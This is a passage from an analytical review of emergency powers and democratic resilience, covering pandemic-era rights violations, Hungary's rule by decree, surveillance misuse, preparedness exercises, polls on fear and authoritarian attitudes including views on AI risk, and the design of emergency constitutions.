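| Second quarter of 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 28 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |

Only 13 governments avoided violations in every quarter. Each country's worst quarter gives a more worrying picture than the table. At some point, 14 of the 69 democracies (about 20%) committed major violations, as did 30 of the 75 other countries (40%). About half of the democracies committed at least moderate violations.

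That level is not very high, since a democracy could reach it by setting no end date for its measures and committing two minor violations of other kinds. Belgium and the United States both peaked at 0.20. The most common violation, restricting the media, is also the hardest to attribute to the pandemic. The coders could not separate new limits on information from old ones, so they took account of how free the press was in general. Some of the 98 countries with major media restrictions had therefore imposed them long before 2020.

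The trend was better than V-Dem's researchers had feared. In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz 2020) rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. A year later, only 19 governments were committing major violations, including long-standing autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the 2020 rating also counted decline before the pandemic.

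Leaders often defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues tested this by comparing violations with reported Covid-19 deaths, controlling for health care resources, the age of the population and other factors. They found no significant relationship. They estimated that a rise of 0.2 in the index, the gap between Belgium's peak and Ghana's, was associated with about 7% fewer reported deaths in that quarter, but the margin of error runs from 26% fewer to 17% more. The data don't support the leaders' defence, but they can't exclude a modest effect in either direction.

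Two kinds of abuse did show a clear link to reported deaths. Countries with more violent enforcement reported more deaths, perhaps because brutality made people less willing to comply or because police turned violent where people were already ignoring the rules. Countries with tighter limits on the media reported fewer deaths. Edgell and colleagues suspect that governments there hid deaths, as Tanzania and Turkmenistan did by reporting few or none for long periods. This is plausible, but the pattern persisted when they used excess mortality, which counts all deaths above the normal number and is harder to falsify. Those figures cover only 63 countries, none in sub-Saharan Africa, so they don't settle the question.

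The choice of death figures matters just as much when comparing democracies with autocracies. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* finds that countries that were more democratic had reported more deaths per million by December 2020. But *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* finds lower excess mortality in countries with better democracies.

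### Courts, parliaments and unlawful emergencies

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion about executive power than Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound*, which held that judges and legislators inevitably defer in a crisis. Its survey of more than 100 countries found that courts insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised ministers and wrote new laws, and regional governments resisted orders from national governments.

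The law professors Ginsburg and Versteeg think theories of emergency rule rely too much on wars and terrorist attacks. In a pandemic, information is spread among hospitals and towns rather than kept secret. The danger unfolds over months, and the national government needs local officials to carry out its orders. All of this gives other institutions time and leverage.

Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both readings are fair, because the number of lawsuits depends on how often governments overreach and on how easily citizens can sue.

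Courts restrained some governments during the pandemic but not others. In Lesotho, Prime Minister Thomas Thabane shut parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled the next month that this was illegal. Parliament met again, and the country's score on the V-Dem index fell from 0.40 to 0.10. Malawi's courts stopped a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions. Bukele defied them, and in May 2021 his allies in the legislature removed the judges responsible. Their replacements allowed him to run for re-election, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. But Bukele had marched soldiers into the legislature in February 2020, before the country had a single confirmed case, so the pandemic was probably more an opportunity for him than a motive.

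Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful states of emergency were substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. This reverses the finding of Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, that autocracies were more likely to violate their constitutions. That study classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful.

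One likely reason is that democratic constitutions contain stricter rules, and few of their drafters had a pandemic in mind. In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency for its 2020 lockdown. That kind allowed the government to limit free movement but not to suspend it, and the stronger kind required parliament's consent in advance. The government had not tried to escape parliament's control, since parliament had voted repeatedly to extend the lockdown. Denmark's government had less excuse in November 2020, when it ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, about 15 million animals, after a mutated virus had spread among them. It then admitted that it had no legal power to order this outside the infected areas. This led to an official inquiry and, in 2022, an early election, which the prime minister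 won.

Breaches like these are serious, but they fall short of an authoritarian response as long as courts can condemn them and voters can punish them. Voters mostly kept the chance to do so. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. Ethiopia, which was not a democracy, postponed its election without agreeing on one. The region of Tigray defied the government by holding its own vote, and the dispute helped cause the civil war that began that November.

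Studies disagree about whether the pandemic worsened existing democratic decline. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites work that finds it did in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India and Indonesia, and other work that finds no such effect in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* says the biggest falls in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index in 2021, in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, were unrelated to the virus. This is too simple for Tunisia, where President Kais Saied suspended parliament under an emergency clause in July 2021 after protests that were partly about the government's handling of the pandemic.

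### Hungary's rule by decree

On March 30, 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to rule by decree with no end date. The law also set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted claims that hindered the response to the virus. Orbán's coalition already held two-thirds of the seats, enough to pass any law or amend the constitution. Decrees therefore did more to let him act quickly and without debate than to expand his powers.

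A Hungarian minister, Gergely Gulyás, predicted that the special powers would end sooner than in most European countries. They lapsed in June 2020, but the government declared a new "state of danger" that November, and parliament kept extending it. In May 2022, with the pandemic fading, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and Orbán declared one over Ukraine. He governed for an entire four-year term under a state of danger (Telex, *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary*, 2026).

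The government used its decrees for much more than the virus and the war. Early in the pandemic it cut important sources of funding for local councils, which the Westminster Foundation for Democracy describes as a covert attack on towns run by the opposition. On February 3, 2026, another decree ended court cases that councils, including Budapest's, had brought over a compulsory payment to the state. Parliament formally had to authorise decrees that overrode its laws, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) calls this safeguard largely illusory when the government has a loyal two-thirds majority. The National Judicial Council, a body of judges, challenged the February decree. On May 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the parts that concerned the courts, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026).

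By then Orbán, who had been in office for 16 years, had lost the election of April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Although Magyar had criticized rule by decree, he asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until the end of May, because at least 160 decrees were still in force and would otherwise all have lapsed at once. The government refused, so the new parliament turned decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting, on May 9, before the emergency expired on May 13.

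The measures that survived in ordinary law were mostly economic, including subsidised fuel prices, a looser cap on shops' profit margins and a pause in loan repayments for some farmers. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) also lists simpler administrative procedures and rules on energy supply. These measures extend the state's role in the economy, but they do not weaken elections or the press.

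Hungary's older "state of crisis caused by mass migration", declared in the mid-2010s, also survived. Magyar's party had campaigned against another emergency, but his government has extended this one to December 31, 2026, even though the conditions that could justify it are absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). The European Commission reported in July that the new government had abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which investigated groups with foreign funding, but that secret surveillance still lacked proper oversight and some laws hampering civic groups remained.

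Hungary is good evidence for the middle version of the claim about crises, since its emergency powers lasted years longer than the danger. It is much weaker evidence for the strong version, because Orbán had been weakening courts and independent media for a decade before the virus arrived, and the emergency did not stop voters from removing him.

### Which powers lapsed

Most other democracies gave up their special powers, though often late. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year sunset clause, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. France repealed its special regime for health emergencies that summer, whereas it had moved its terrorism powers into ordinary law. The United States ended its national emergency over Covid-19 in April 2023. Several American states went further and cut their governors' emergency powers, which Schwab (2026) calls a shortsighted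 overcorrection in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*.

Governments can keep some of the power they gain in a crisis even after emergency laws expire. England's lockdowns rested mainly on a public health act of 1984, not on the temporary Coronavirus Act. Critics argued that ministers were stretching a law meant for infected individuals to cover the whole population, but the Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading in December 2020. A future minister could therefore rely on that precedent to order a lockdown under the same act.

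Governments also used health powers for other purposes while those powers lasted. American border officials invoked a 1944 health law to turn migrants away more than 2.5 million times before the policy ended in May 2023. Thailand banned gatherings under an emergency decree from March 2020 to September 2022, and prosecuted well over a thousand people who had joined political protests. Many of those cases continued after the decree ended.

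The evidence that surveillance tools were misused comes from individual cases, so it can't show how common misuse was. Singapore's government promised that its contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also demand the data and had done so in a murder inquiry. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case. In Mainz, Germany, police investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant obtained the details of 21 people from a private check-in app, although the law forbade it.

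In Israel the domestic security service, Shin Bet, traced infections with a phone-tracking system that it had built to fight terrorism. The Supreme Court required a law authorizing this in April 2020 and restricted the practice a year later. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that Shin Bet had also used phone tracking in May 2021 to send threatening messages to Palestinians whom it accused of violence at the Al-Aqsa mosque. Because the system existed before the pandemic, the case mainly shows a security tool being used for public health, rather than pandemic surveillance being kept for security purposes.

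The clearest abuse was in China, where officials in Henan province tried to stop a protest over frozen bank deposits in June 2022 by turning the health codes on more than 1,300 people's phones red, which barred them from travelling. The authorities later punished five officials. After China abandoned its zero-Covid policy, the city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion personal records, while some other cities turned their health codes into general passes for public services.

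Technical design could limit misuse more reliably than promises. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales, like many others in Europe, used a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes and compared them on the phone. There was no central list of contacts for the police to request.

### What the exercises found

Several governments had rehearsed a pandemic shortly before one arrived. In October 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation in which about 950 officials, doctors and emergency planners dealt with the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that might kill up to 400,000 people. The report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were inadequate for a severe pandemic and identified social care as a weak point. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff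 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved twelve states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza from China that would make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and medicines at home. Officials drafted their report in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19, so they had very little time to act on it.

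Both exercises predicted the problems well, so the failure was in what governments did afterwards. But the exercises were also limited because both were based on influenza. The public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza from spreading and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. It contained no plan for mass testing or a lockdown. This partly supports Wildavsky's objection to anticipation, because detailed preparation for one danger was of limited use against a slightly different one.

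### Whether preparation saved lives

Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on their preparedness for epidemics, including their laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then had some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries during the pandemic. Early studies found that the ranking did not predict deaths, or even that countries with higher scores did worse.

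Reported deaths are a misleading test of preparedness, because well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths carefully. For example, suppose that 20% of people are over 65 in one country and 4% in another, and that in a reference country the virus kills 600 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 10 of every 100,000 younger people. At those rates, the older country should expect 128 deaths per 100,000 people and the younger one about 34. If they report 120 and 20, the older country seems to have done six times worse. But if their excess mortality is 125 and 80, the older country did about as well as expected, and the younger one lost more than twice as many people as expected.

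Ledesma and colleagues made this kind of adjustment in 2023. They divided estimates of excess deaths by the number expected from each country's age structure and adjusted for national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores on the index had lower mortality. The result is encouraging, but it disappeared when they used the estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Several of the researchers had also helped to create the index.

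A larger comparison of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found that preparedness scores did not predict infections. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. The index recorded some of these weaknesses in 2019, ranking the United States 175th for access to health care, but the overall score obscured them because the country's laboratories were excellent. A plan can also fail because leaders ignore it, which an inventory of laboratories cannot measure.

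### Whether preparation spared people coercion

Studies of the index did not test whether better-prepared governments had less need for harsh measures. The British inquiry comes closest. In November 2025 it reported that if ministers had introduced milder restrictions sooner, while there were still few cases, the compulsory lockdown of March 2020 might have been shorter or unnecessary. It also cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Both findings depend on models of what people would have done, but they fit the way epidemics grow, since each week of delay multiplies the infections that later restrictions must bring down.

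South Korea had prepared differently. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, parliament changed the law to let health officials collect infected people's phone locations and card payments without a warrant. In 2020 the country tested and traced quickly and never imposed a national lockdown. But officials also published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could identify some of them. Early preparation seems to have spared South Koreans the coercion of a national lockdown by subjecting some of them to coercive surveillance.

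Preparing laws in advance did not necessarily give legislators more say over them either. After Exercise Cygnus, British officials drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. But Parliament had not debated the draft before the virus came, and then had only four days to examine the legislation.

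## What frightened citizens want

Parliaments and courts will find it harder to restrain a government in a crisis if most voters want it to act as it sees fit. Theories of crisis government usually assume that frightened people do want this, even when they don't panic. Since 2001 researchers have questioned hundreds of thousands of people about terrorism and Covid-19, sometimes during the crisis. The answers depend a good deal on the question, because people may accept a two-month curfew without wanting a president who can ignore parliament.

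### Whose attitudes change

In psychology, an authoritarian predisposition is a person's lasting preference for obedience and conformity over independence and diversity. American researchers often measure it by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance, so that the answers don't simply repeat people's political opinions.

Researchers have disagreed about whom a threat affects. Feldman and Stenner's *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997) found that a sense of threat to society did not make everyone more authoritarian, but seemed to activate authoritarianism in people already predisposed to it. Hetherington and Suhay's *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror* (2011) found almost the reverse in two national surveys from the years after September 11. Strongly predisposed people favoured aggressive policies and fewer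 civil liberties whether or not they felt threatened, while less authoritarian people came to support these positions when they feared terrorism.

An example with invented figures shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose 40% of people are strongly predisposed, and a pollster asks whether the police should be able to hold suspects without charge.

| Support for detention without charge | Strongly predisposed people | Everyone else | Whole public |
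|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 70% | 30% | 46% |
| If the threat activates the predisposition | 85% | 20% | 46% |
| If the threat moves everyone else | 70% | 45% | 55% |

If a threat activates an authoritarian predisposition, people without it may react by becoming more tolerant, so overall support for emergency measures can stay the same while the country becomes much more divided. If the threat instead moves everyone else toward the views of the predisposed, the two groups become more alike and the government gains a majority it did not have before. The second account, Hetherington and Suhay's, is therefore more worrying for anyone who relies on moderate voters to resist emergency measures.

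Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, think both accounts are right, but about different threats. Physical threat is fear for one's safety, and it makes people who are not normally authoritarian more so. Normative threat is a sense that leaders have failed or that society no longer agrees on basic values, and it activates the predisposition to authoritarianism. After September 11, Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol and trust in government rose sharply, so only physical threat increased. By contrast, after a suicide bomber killed 22 people in Manchester during the 2017 British election campaign, the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, linked the attacks to foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and the press attacked him for it.

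The British Election Study was interviewing a new random group of about 1,000 people every day when the Manchester bomb went off, and 16,411 of the 34,464 interviews in that round took place after the attack. Stevens and Banducci compared the answers from before and after. They found that fear of terrorism made less authoritarian people more conservative, while authoritarian people became more conservative because they were disillusioned with established parties and leaders.

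This explains the earlier disagreement well, though the evidence comes mainly from one campaign, in which other things also changed from day to day. The explanation also suggests that political unity after an attack might calm some voters. But an opposition that kept quiet to calm them would stop scrutinising the government just when it was asking for new powers.

### Terrorism moves opinion a little

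Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined the results of 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 participants. It converted each result into a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. On average, terrorism had a correlation of 0.13 with hostility to outsiders, 0.13 with conservative attitudes, and 0.09 with rallying behind the nation and its leaders.

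These effects are small. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people's attitudes. It is equivalent to a shift from 50 to about 57, on a scale from 0 to 100, for someone who felt neutral about the Republican Party.

Even that may be too high, because nearly half of the studies surveyed people only once, which can't show whether fear of terrorism made people conservative or conservatives were already more afraid of terrorism. In studies of exposure to a particular attack, such as those comparing interviews before and after it, the correlation with conservatism was only 0.07. By the same conversion, that would be a move of about four points.

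The outcomes closest to authoritarian rule had slightly higher correlations. The correlation was 0.16 for support for strict security policies at the expense of civil liberties, and 0.17 for right-wing authoritarianism, a scale of attitudes such as deference to established authority. But a person can score high on both and still expect to be able to remove the government in an election.

People rallied behind their leaders much more after the September 11 attacks than after other terrorist attacks. Studies of September 11 found an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 in studies of other attacks, and the effect was practically zero in Israel. In *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) conclude that much of the European evidence came from exceptional cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris.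 President George W. Bush's popularity in late 2001 is therefore a poor guide to how people usually respond to attacks.

The effects probably fade fast. When at least a day passed between the exposure and the questions, the correlation with hostility to outsiders fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The correlation with conservatism fell from 0.14 to 0.08, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Only 22 of the 326 studies followed opinion over time, so it is uncertain how long the change lasts. Researchers have also hardly studied people in the countries with the most terrorism, such as Nigeria and Pakistan.

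### Health, rights and strong leaders

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, while governments were imposing Covid-19 restrictions. At the start of that period, 77% of respondents were willing to give up some of their rights and freedoms during the crisis. The share was highest in China and lowest in Japan, at 42%.

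An experiment in six democracies in the spring of 2020 tested whether fear caused this willingness. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw an explanation of how fast the virus could spread and pictures of overwhelmed hospitals. Everyone then answered the same questions, some about sacrifices "during a crisis like the current one" and others about how to govern the country in general.

The warnings increased worry about health by only 0.128 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Alsan and colleagues therefore scaled up the results to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of extra worry. The table gives their estimates and the approximate changes that the warnings themselves produced, which are 0.128 times as large.

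| Question | Average without the warnings | Change due to the warnings | Estimated change for one standard deviation more worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to give up own rights | 72% | +2 points | +16 points |
| Willing to let the government control the media | 60% | +3 points | +21 points |
| Willing to suspend democratic procedures and give the leader more power | 45% | +2 points | +14 points |
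| Approval of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections (1 to 4) | 2.7 | +0.08 | +0.66 |
| Approval of a democratic political system (1 to 4) | 3.3 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

The result for a strong leader is the best evidence that fear can make people want authoritarian rule. It is statistically solid, and the question did not mention a crisis or a time limit. Yet approval of democracy did not fall, and it stayed well above approval of a strong leader. Many people evidently approve of both, and some may have in mind a decisive prime minister rather than a dictator. The scaled-up figures assume that eight times as much worry would have eight times the effect, which nobody tested.

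Participants had to say how many of every 100 expected deaths a measure must prevent before they would support it. For arresting people who left home without permission, the average was 52, and extra worry did not clearly change it. Extra worry did make people readier to let the government track phones.

Alsan and colleagues also used changes in local death rates, since a bad week in one region frightens people there more than people elsewhere. They estimated that each standard deviation of worry raised willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 23 points and willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 points. This method and the experiment have different weaknesses, so their broad agreement is reassuring. The size of the effect on willingness to suspend democratic procedures is less certain, because the experiment's margin of error runs from about zero to 28 points.

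People with less power were less willing to give up their rights. Those in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than those in the richest, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also less willing.

Willingness to give up rights fell as people became less afraid. By mid-June 2020 it was up to a fifth of a standard deviation lower than in late March, but it still averaged 75% over the whole period. The surveys ended in January 2021, before most governments had given up their special powers, so they can't show whether people wanted those powers to outlast the danger.

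News about abuses can push opinion the other way. In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) told randomly chosen people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. These people became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them for good, but not more supportive of democratic procedures. A free press may therefore limit the effect of fear. This is one reason to worry about the 60% who would have let the government control the media.

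Lockdowns also seem to have increased satisfaction with democracy. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that was under way in western Europe in March 2020, when seven of the countries locked down. It compares people who answered just before their country's lockdown with similar people who answered just after it. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher afterwards by about 3% of the scale, and support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 points higher. Left–right views did not change.

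Bol and colleagues think people were rewarding governments for making a necessary decision to lock down. Support did not rise with the number of deaths, and closing schools or workplaces did not raise it either, so fear of the virus alone doesn't explain the pattern. But nobody could yet have seen the lockdowns working, since deaths follow infections by weeks. People may have approved of the decision itself, or been relieved that somebody had made one. The survey ended on April 3, so it can't show how long the approval lasted.

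A ruler could exploit this goodwill, as theories of crisis government predict. But the people who gave up rights in 2020 mostly did so temporarily, to elected governments and for a stated purpose, and many came to view democracy more favorably as a result. The experiment on strong leaders suggests that some of them might also have given up more.

### What Americans want done about AI

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving "rogue" AI systems, POLITICO published a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". Half said that developers should pause (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). The news may have raised these figures. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers warned publicly in September that AI might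 kill everyone.

The wording matters too, because somebody who sees a modest chance of disaster a century from now could honestly call it a moderate risk. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely. But Jain (2026) points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly all of those who thought extinction likely ranked other things higher. People can hold a frightening belief without feeling the kind of fear that terrorist attacks and full hospitals produce, so the findings on terrorism and Covid-19 may not carry over to AI.

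When voters have to choose between policies, most prefer ordinary regulation. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that respondents preferred compulsory safety standards for the most advanced AI models to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording somewhat favored the standards, which explicitly covered biological weapons and loss of human control, while the alternative left all responsibility to users. Respondents also preferred the standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. Half the public may therefore support a pause when asked about it alone, though many of the same people may prefer safety rules when given the choice.

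None of this is evidence that people want authoritarian rule, because a pause or a safety law would restrict companies. Even a voter who wants Congress to ban advanced AI is asking an elected legislature to act.

Distrust also makes it harder for any one leader to gain from fear of AI. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to handle it (The Washington Times, 2026). In a Fox News poll three months earlier, eight in ten wanted careful development but disagreed about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). After September 11, by contrast, most Americans were ready to trust the president they already had.

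Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans what emergency powers the government should have over AI. The closest question, from the AI Policy Institute, asked whether government or companies should lead on AI standards. Respondents chose government by 62% to 24%, but setting standards is not an emergency power. A useful survey would separate the questions, as Alsan and colleagues did. It would ask whether officials should be able to shut down a dangerous AI system, whether the president should be able to do so without Congress or a court, and whether the president should be able to censor news or delay an election during an AI emergency. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first read about a serious AI accident. If reading about it raised support only for the shutdown, that would suggest that people who fear AI want safety. If it also raised support for censorship or a delayed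 election, there would be much better evidence for the warnings about an authoritarian reaction.

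## How the design of emergency law changes what governments do

Governments can write rules in advance for their own conduct in a crisis, just as they do for reactors and medicines. About nine in ten constitutions now include emergency provisions. In a city fire, for example, crews may have to tear down houses in the fire's path to save the rest, and R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances and Emergencies* (2021) discusses whether a legislature must first meet, debate and vote. Without a rule made beforehand, the decision falls to whoever acts fastest. But such rules do little good if governments ignore them, and they may do harm by giving a ruler powers he would otherwise have had to ask for.

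### The parts of an emergency constitution

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares 351 past and present constitutions. The table shows how common some of the main provisions are among constitutions with emergency rules.

| Question | Provision | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares? | The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
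| Who approves? | Somebody other than the declarer must approve | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| On what grounds? | Natural disasters count | 7% (1950) | 38% (2017) |
| For how long? | There is a time limit, and the legislature votes on extensions | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| With which powers? | The government may suspend some rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |
| With which powers? | Nobody may dissolve the legislature | 4% (1979) | 15% (2017) |

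Constitutional drafters have given more heads of state the power to declare an emergency, and on more grounds, while also adding checks on what happens after the declaration. Even so, nearly two-thirds of these constitutions lack a time limit backed by a vote. *Permanent Emergency* calls this an "exit problem" because drafters spell out how an emergency begins but not how it ends.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also scored each constitution on an index of emergency powers. It averages six components, each scored from 0 (the tightest limits) to 1 (no effective limits). Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and three measure the powers it gains by doing so. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so constitutional wording alone can't explain why autocrats abuse emergencies more.

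Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Viktor Orbán's party wrote it within about a year of taking office, so the text may reflect what the government already wanted as much as it explains what the government did later. The same doubt applies to every comparison between permissive and strict constitutions.

### Whether stricter rules mean fewer emergencies

*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) studied declarations between 1985 and 2014. Where the rules made it easier to declare an emergency, governments declared more of them after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. A government that fears for its survival probably doesn't let a procedural hurdle stop it. Peltz linked democratic decline to emergencies over turmoil inside a country, so these hurdles seem to work better against the emergencies that threaten democracy less.

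Countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than the rest. This suggests that a written clause restrains governments, but the finding is a simple comparison of averages, and the few countries without such clauses may be unusual in other ways. The United States is arguably one of these countries, and its presidents declare emergencies mainly to impose sanctions on foreigners, which many governments do under ordinary law.

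*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2020) covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when there were more terrorist attacks, and repression generally rose substantially once they had. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks, perhaps because emergencies don't work, or because governments declare them when they expect more violence. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected emergencies to be unpopular.

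### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

Emergency powers exist partly to save lives. The two economists tested whether they do in a 2022 study of natural disasters, which governments can't stage to gain power. It covers up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. Their estimate amounts to this:

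*log of people killed = β × log of people affected + γ × emergency powers + an allowance for the previous year's deaths + controls for income, population, type of government and region*

More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The pattern would be the reverse if those powers saved lives. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall.

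Bjørnskov and Voigt think more people die where constitutions grant stronger emergency powers because governments use the powers for other purposes, such as silencing critics or extending regulation, and may get in the way of private relief. Another possibility is that states whose constitutions let them suspend many rights also tend to neglect building codes and hospitals. One of their results fits this second explanation better. If using the powers caused the deaths, the link between constitutional powers and deaths should be stronger after a government declares an emergency, but it was much the same with or without a declaration. They caution that this part of the estimate is imprecise.

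They found that disaster-prone countries had not written more permissive constitutions, which rules out one form of reverse causation. But constitutions rarely change, so the method mostly compares countries with each other.

Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare, especially in serious disasters. Their detailed results, though, also link abuses of physical rights, such as freedom from torture, to broader emergency powers. The first finding supports stricter conditions for declaring an emergency, and the second supports narrower powers during one.

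### When governments break the rules

The 2022 study with Mahdi Khesali judged that governments broke the law in 115 of 853 declared emergencies, by declaring them unlawfully, ignoring the constitution during them, or prolonging them beyond the permitted time. The other 87% or so were lawful by this test, which is some evidence that governments take the rules seriously. But a permissive rule is easy to obey, so a lawful emergency can still do great harm.

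Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were also more common in recessions, in countries with two legislative chambers, and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. Unlawfulness was more common where the second chamber had to approve the declaration. Governments may be tempted to skip the extra vote, or the requirement may create one more rule to break.

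The second explanation doesn't work for broad grounds, because a longer list of grounds should make it easier to act lawfully. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more permissive provisions also went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. The most likely reason is that governments that dislike limits both write loose rules and break them.

### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 making emergency powers harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend its powers for two months, but the next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". After about six months, a little over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

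The French emergency that began in 2015 suggests how Ackerman's rule might work. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and most later ones with around 90% in favour. Only the third, in May 2016, drew much opposition, passing by 46 votes to 20. That is just under 70%, so the rule would have ended the emergency then. Two months later a terrorist killed 86 people in Nice, and the Assembly voted for another extension by 489 to 26. Requiring a larger majority for each extension protects people only if the minority is willing to vote no, which it seldom is straight after an attack.

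Orbán's two-thirds majority in Hungary could have won the 60% vote but not the 70% one. It could also have removed the rule from the constitution, so the rule needs protection from the majority it is meant to restrain.

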